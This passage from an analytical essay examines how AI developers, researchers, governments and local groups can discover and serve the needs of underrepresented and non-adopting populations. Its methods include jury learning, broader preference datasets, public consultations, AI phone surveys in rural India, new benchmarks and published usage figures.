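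Blasi and colleagues worked out which languages would take priority under each setting, using systems that predate ChatGPT. Counting by person favoured populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which existing technology generally served well. Intermediate settings favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. Settings closer to counting by group favoured the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. Actual research followed none of these settings closely. The size of the economy behind a language predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of speakers did. *GlobalBench*, by Song, Khanuja and colleagues, is a later and still growing collection of tests that tracks benefit per speaker and how equally languages share it.

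All these scores equate accuracy with benefit. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that people may benefit differently from the same performance. As with legal advice, a mediocre model could do more good, or more harm, to someone without a doctor than a better model does to someone with one. A developer choosing between Models A and B in practice would have to know what people in each group would do without either model.

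### Who has to act?

A principle about whose needs matter doesn't settle who has to meet them. The Encyclopedia describes a view that someone's need places demands only on people who already have some relationship with them. On a looser view, extreme need, but not lesser need, can also place demands on strangers. On either view, a company that offers a chatbot in a country owes something to its users there, because it has a relationship with them. At the least, it should check that the model works for them and tell them where it doesn't. It owes less to people it has never dealt with, unless its product harms them, as when a clinic replaces its receptionist with a chatbot.

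A company that does much more than this on its own may fall behind competitors that don't, which is a reason for rules that bind all of them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes governments as best placed to make such rules. Governments can also pay for work that has no customers, such as a speech system for a language whose speakers are few and poor. But some governments lack the money, and others contribute to the exclusion. Afghan women shut out of education, for example, can't rely on their government to improve their AI tutor.

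Local developers often know best what to build. A team in Nairobi can learn Kenya's pension rules much more easily than one in San Francisco. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. According to Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, countries in the Global South have new choices in building their own AI as China, India and the Gulf states offer more technology.

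But knowing how to help someone doesn't create a duty to pay for the help. The team in Nairobi has far less money than OpenAI or Google, and it can't do much if the underlying model handles Swahili badly or costs more than Kenyan customers can afford. Large developers should do what only they can, such as improving the underlying model in more languages, setting prices that local teams can pay and publishing honest results. Governments should pay for useful work that no customer will fund, and richer governments should help where poorer ones can't afford to. To help a Kenyan teacher with their pension, the government could publish the rules clearly, a large developer could supply an affordable model that handles Swahili well, and the team in Nairobi could build the service and earn a living from it.

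## How can the needs of more populations be studied and acted on?

Researchers know how to reach many of the people whom chat logs leave out. They can recruit in more countries, seek out people who avoid chatbots, and use phone surveys to reach people who can't read. But there is seldom a clear way for their findings to influence a model. In the best-documented case, OpenAI changed its written rules for ChatGPT's behaviour after consulting about 1,000 people, but its published accounts don't show whether the model then behaved differently. Most projects so far have also asked how a model should answer rather than what people need help with.

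### Giving some people's answers more weight

Zhou and colleagues' cheapest proposal is to keep the data developers already have but give more weight to non-adopters' judgments. For this they recommend jury learning, a method from Gordon, Patel and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022).

Gordon and colleagues wanted software to decide whether an online comment is toxic, a question on which people often disagree. In their data, 17,280 people had rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. When the researchers reduced the scale to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. Developers usually train software on the majority's answer, which overrides everyone else. Jury learning works like this:

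1. The researchers train a model to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. Whoever runs the website decides who should sit on the jury. Of 12 seats, for example, six might go to women and four to Black raters.
3. The software picks raters at random who fit the description, predicts each one's score and averages the scores.
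4. It repeats this with many juries, takes the middle result as the verdict, and reports how many juries would have decided otherwise.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. Non-White raters' share of the jury seats was nearly three times their share of the raters in an existing toxicity dataset. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, so the choice of judges can matter a good deal. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of weighting "tested", but it was tested on judging whether comments are toxic, not on judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful.

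The jurors are real people, and a model predicts their votes. Its predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. Since a score of 1 counts as toxic, an error of 0.62 can easily flip one juror's vote. Errors in different directions mostly cancel out over many juries, but errors remain if the model misjudges a whole group in the same way.

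Weighting also requires enough people in each group. Gordon and colleagues' software blocks users from including a group with too few raters and prompts them to collect more data. Non-adopters may often be such a group. Suppose 25 of 500 judges have never used a chatbot, which is about the highest share consistent with Zhou and colleagues' check of Prolific. To give them half the vote, a developer would have to count each of them 19 times as heavily as each of the other 475. The result would be only about as precise as one from 95 equally weighted judges, because half the vote would depend on 25 people. Recruiting more non-adopters, as Zhou and colleagues did for their own survey, costs more but adds more people's opinions, which weighting cannot do.

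### Recruiting a wider range of judges

The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, came from an early attempt to have people from many countries judge language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants described how a model should behave, then held conversations on subjects they chose and scored answers from 21 models. About 16% of participants had never knowingly used a language model.

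Kirk and colleagues used the scores to simulate one group choosing a model for everyone. They drew 100 people from a group, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how others had rated it. In the American sample, a panel of men tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. A panel of white people served the population as a whole slightly better than a representative panel did, but served non-white people worse, so a good average can hide a worse result for a minority. Even the most popular model, when shown beside three others chosen at random, was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time.

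PRISM is still a poor guide to the Global South. Its participants all spoke English and did paid tasks online, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. But money isn't the main obstacle to asking more people. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying all 1,500 cost about £16,000. Prolific's fees and the researchers' time would add to that, but it is a small sum for a company that trains language models. Interviewing people who are offline would cost far more per person.

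*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what PRISM's participants had written about how a model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some to hear unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should act like a person and how strict its safeguards should be, and they often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. People can't express any of these distinctions if they can only choose between two answers.

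The percentages are rough. Two researchers who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers averaged 40 words, so people surely left out things they care about. They also described how they want a model to answer, so a developer could learn that the retired teacher wants truthful answers without learning about the pension.

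Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a wide sample does little good if participants can only choose among similar answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. For instance, one answer to someone grieving might offer the comfort of faith, and another might say that healing takes time. People's choices varied widely within every country.

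The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, the same corner of the cultural map where Nguyen and Ahmad found their models. Only 41% of people's preferences fell in the area the models covered. This limits what a developer can learn from preference data. If a religious woman in Brazil must choose among four secular answers, her choice doesn't show whether she would have liked a religious one.

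Developers usually generate the four answers separately, and they come out much the same. Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models trained on preferences among these more varied answers moved clearly towards whichever values the researchers were aiming for. They beat their original versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, while models trained on the usual answers stayed close to 50%. GPT-4o judged those comparisons, and it made mistakes on 14–22% of a hand-labelled test set. But it judged both methods, so its mistakes probably don't explain such a large difference.

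The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The participants also wrote many of the requests themselves, so they could raise problems that no developer had thought of. Any developer can train on the dataset, including those that couldn't afford to collect it. But it covers no African country, and the participants came through a data-labelling platform, so it's unlikely to include many people who avoid computers.

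### Asking the public

Companies have also started to ask people directly what they want from AI. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans from an online panel, including people who don't use AI. Given a list of 17 hopes for AI, 48% put curing diseases among their top three and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Therapy and reducing loneliness came near the bottom. The national figures are precise, with a sampling error of 0.6 percentage points, but they aren't much use to someone designing a chatbot, because an option like "helping people with disabilities" is too broad to show what a blind person in Ohio struggles with.

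Anthropic links the survey results to its proposals for government policy but mentions no change to Claude. It also plans to survey people outside the United States. In *Inviting hard questions* (Anthropic, 2026), the company asks the public to send questions about AI and promises to report what it does in response. If it keeps that promise, outsiders could more easily judge whether the answers make any difference. They have reason to want evidence, since only 15% of the Americans surveyed trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

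OpenAI has come closer to showing an effect. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. With the help of models, researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

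People's answers changed the rules, but that doesn't mean they changed a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules, which OpenAI usually writes up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour. Some of the proposals only clarified existing principles, so the model may already have behaved that way. To show that the participants changed ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to compare its answers to the same requests before and after the change, and rule out the effects of other training. OpenAI's published scores for how well successive models follow the rules have improved, but they can't isolate the effect of one consultation.

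The participants also had little power. OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the rankings and made the final decision. It didn't ask participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI had some good reasons to keep control. People who judge one political message at a time may not consider what happens when someone sends a million of them. But a company can use the same arrangement to collect approval for what it already planned to do.

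Critics have warned for years that involving people in AI development can become exploitative. Zhou and colleagues cite Sloane and colleagues (2022) for this point, and Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, ask who mainly benefits from participation. Kirk and colleagues concede that participation "remains thin" because the people whose feedback makes models useful don't usually share in the profits.

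Better pay addresses part of this criticism. Community Alignment's participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. To give people power as well, a company could promise in advance to work on the three problems that a panel ranks highest. A company unwilling to do that could at least publish what it rejected and why. OpenAI described some of the proposals it turned down.

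The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, runs a broader consultation called the Global Dialogues. By the time of its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the project had held seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It describes the participants as a representative sample of the globe, but that can't be right, because two-thirds of them use AI for emotional support at least once a month, whereas Microsoft estimates that fewer than one in five working-age people worldwide use generative AI at all. The results are better read as the views of people who are online and comfortable with AI. The index offers its findings to policymakers and developers but doesn't name a model that has changed because of them.

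Language also limits who can take part. The United Nations Development Programme offered its survey, *AI and Human Development* (UNDP), in 36 languages and reached more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. OpenAI's participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to read the requests in English.

### Can a model answer on people's behalf?

Instead of recruiting people, a developer could ask a language model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old farmer in Bihar. Researchers call the result a simulated respondent or a digital twin. Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, describes using answers from the Global Dialogues to test how well models predict what different groups would say.

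Such tests are needed because a simulation can hide differences within the group it represents. Suppose 60% of farmers most want advice about prices and 40% most want advice about pests. A model that plays a farmer 100 times may answer "prices" nearly every time, because that is the most likely answer. Its answers would match the majority but hide what the other 40% want. The model may also rely on stereotypes, as the one that Durmus and colleagues tested sometimes did. Jury learning should preserve more of the differences between people, because it predicts each person's ratings from that person's own past ratings.

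The people a developer knows least about are the hardest to simulate, and simulations of them are the hardest to check. The Global Dialogues take place online, so they can't be used to test how well a model imitates people who are never online. Simulated respondents may still be useful for trying out a questionnaire before real people answer it.

### Reaching people who can't read a survey

A phone survey might reach a farmer in Bihar. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) tested this kind of approach with 315 married women in four rural districts of Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Of these women, 38% had no formal schooling and another 44% had only been to primary school. Twenty-one local volunteers each surveyed 15 women, using one of six methods. The ten questions were always the same, beginning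 with age and education and ending with contraception and who decides whether the woman will have another child.

| Method | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer reads questions aloud and fills in a paper form | 60 | 46% |
| Written form on a phone, with optional audio | 60 | 51% |
| Spoken questions on a web page, answered by tapping | 45 | 68% |
| Automated phone call | 60 | 74% |
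| Phone call with an AI agent that reassures and reminds women they can skip questions | 45 | 83% |
| The same, with local forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

The 89% figure is the average share of questions that women answered, not the share of women who finished. Across all six methods, only 86 of the 315 women answered the last question.

Reading difficulties can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers with paper forms read every question aloud. Perhaps women found it easier to discuss contraception with a voice on the phone than with a volunteer from the area. If so, phone surveys could uncover the sensitive needs that Zhou and colleagues feared their video interviews had missed. Local knowledge may have helped too. The volunteers asked community health workers which greetings and forms of address people use, and which of five synthetic voices sounded most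 suitable.

These results are uncertain because Maurya assigned methods to volunteers by what was practical, not at random, and each method had only three or four volunteers. Differences between volunteers using the same method weren't statistically significant, but a test with so few could easily miss one who was unusually persuasive. The increase from 83% to 89% could be chance. Maurya also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a woman who wants to please a friendly caller may answer more questions without answering truthfully.

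The women also weren't told that the caller was an AI, and no ethics board had approved the study. Maurya worried that explaining this would confuse people who had little experience of AI. I don't think that worry justifies the omission, given how intimate the questions were.

 

A voice that says "hmm" and uses the respectful words people use for relatives can lead a woman to trust it in a way she might not trust software. Maurya plans to compare calls in which women are told about the AI with calls in which they aren't. Until that comparison is done, nobody knows how much of the improvement depended on women thinking they were talking to a person.

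None of the ten questions was about what the women needed help with. But a similar call could include a question about what they last had to get someone else to read, fill in or find out for them. It would still miss women who have no phone or can't speak on one in private.

### Turning a need into a test

Once researchers have found a need, they can write a benchmark for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with existing benchmarks. A test of factual questions could include what AirDrop is, or how pensions work for retired teachers. A web-browsing test could have a model book a medical appointment or file a tax return with free software, as well as shop. Other researchers have studied how models can help doctors get an insurer's approval for treatment, and this work could extend to helping patients understand what their policy covers. Most tasks like these have right answers, so they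 are fairly easy to mark.

Their more ambitious proposal is the task for a patient with surgery in a week. They call this kind of task "sensemaking" because the person has to deal with something unfamiliar in a short time. The model would teach the patient gradually, like a tutor. Researchers would ask whether the patient felt in control and understood more, and also whether they had learned how to handle similar problems.

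This is a sketch of a benchmark, and building it would be difficult. A patient can feel in control after reading a fluent answer that is wrong about painkillers, so a nurse or doctor would also have to check the advice. The researchers would need a comparison group using a hospital leaflet or a web search, since most people understand their operation better after a week of thinking about it. They would also need new patients for every model. Each test might take months, whereas a programming benchmark can run overnight, and by then the developer would have released another model. As a compromise, researchers could study patients once, find out which features of an answer helped them, and have experts look for those features in later models' answers.

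People other than developers can also write tests for AI models. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* (Collective Intelligence Project) introduces Weval, which lets anyone contribute to measuring AI systems. A teachers' union could use a tool like this to publish its own questions about pensions, along with how well each model answered them. Developers could ignore the scores, but the union's members could still use them to decide which model to avoid.

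### Letting local groups choose and build

Local groups can decide what is worth testing or building. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, a Center for Global Development blog post, argues that only local people can judge whether a system works for them. The Swahili spoken inland in the Democratic Republic of the Congo differs from that of the Kenyan coast, and a Rwandan mother may speak mostly Kinyarwanda but use French words when she talks about health. An engineer in California is unlikely to notice when a model gets these differences wrong.

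The post names Masakhane, which works on African languages, and AI4Bharat, which works on Indian ones. Both do research and collect language data from scattered communities. The post also describes Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that used more than a million real questions and answers to adapt its service for pregnant women and new mothers. Groups like these can act on a need as soon as they find it, without having to persuade a foreign company that it matters.

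A regional team can also adapt a whole model, as AceGPT's developers did for Arabic. But the adapted model may still not suit the region, and AceGPT wouldn't answer some of Nguyen and Ahmad's questions.

Cost is the biggest obstacle. Organisations often collect data for one service and keep it to themselves, or share it without checking it well enough for others to use. If one company paid for thousands of hours of Hausa recordings and published them, its competitors could use them for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

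The Center for Global Development's post proposes a market to solve this. Governments, charities and companies would put money into a common fund, which would pay people for useful data. Members of similar communities elsewhere would check the data, and everyone could use it. The post cites a fund that successfully encouraged companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. It acknowledges that the design is unfinished. Contributors might agree to approve each other's bad work, and a fair price is hard to set because it's hard to trace how much a particular recording improved a model.

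Local groups can also leave people out. Young men in a city are easier to record than an elderly woman on a bad phone line, and the post warns against relying on technology centres such as Nairobi and Bangalore. A funder could ask a local group who had no chance of taking part, as critics ask OpenAI.

### Publishing usage by language and region

AI companies could also help others find the gaps. Daniel Björkegren, in a blog post for the Center for Global Development, asks them to publish figures on how poorer people use their products. Averages for a whole country aren't enough, because the first people to use AI in a poor country tend to be rich. Björkegren suggests breaking usage down in three ways:

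- By device, because people with less money usually have cheaper phones and often no computer.
- By language, including how often people give up or the model fails in each one.
- By urban or rural location.

The language figures could be especially useful for showing whom AI reaches. If 95% of Claude conversations in India were in English, AI would be reaching very different people than if 40% were in local languages. Researchers could compare each language's share of conversations with its share of speakers in the census. This would show which languages' speakers are underrepresented, but not whether they lack internet access, get poor answers or don't want a chatbot.

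Björkegren also wants new categories for what people ask about, because the companies' existing categories suit office work. Björkegren's team studied teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a custom chatbot. The teachers used it more often than web search, mostly to look up facts, but they also asked about insurance claims and how to deal with their supervisors. Classifying all these questions as "education" would hide needs unrelated to teaching.

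These figures would have weaknesses too. A cheap phone is only a rough sign of poverty, and many people in poor countries use a model through someone else's service. OpenAI, for instance, might count a farming service as one business customer and know nothing about the thousands of farmers who use it. In a small language community, readers could also work out from detailed figures what particular people asked, so companies would have to leave out very small groups.

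Companies can refuse Björkegren's request, but governments could make compliance a legal duty. OpenAI already publishes a summary of its training data under European Union law, and a table of conversations by language would probably be easier to produce. A country with few paying customers might struggle to enforce such a rule alone, since a company could leave, so several countries would do better to adopt it together.

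### Matching the method to the decision

These proposals reach different people and can change different decisions.

| Proposal | Whom it reaches | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and juries | People who already judge answers | Whose judgment counts most |
| Wider preference data | Mostly online workers, in more countries and languages | Which answers training rewards |
| Public consultations | Mostly people online, including some who don't use AI | A company's rules and policies |
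| Voice surveys | People who can't read but can use a phone | Which needs developers know about |
| New benchmarks | Whoever supplies the problems | What developers measure and fix |
| Local building | People whom the local group knows | What gets built, and in which language |
| Usage figures | Existing users | Where companies, governments and charities look next |

A developer who wanted to serve rural Bihar would need several methods. Usage figures might show that hardly anyone there uses a chatbot in a local language, but not why. A phone survey that openly used AI could then ask women what they had trouble with. If many said they couldn't find out which government benefits their household qualified for, a local organisation could write a few hundred questions about those benefits, get the answers from people who know the rules, and publish how well each model answered. If a company had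 promised beforehand to fix the worst results, women who had never opened a chatbot would have influenced what the company worked on.

The survey might also find that most of the women would rather have an official who answers the phone. That would be useful to know, but the state government would have to act on it.
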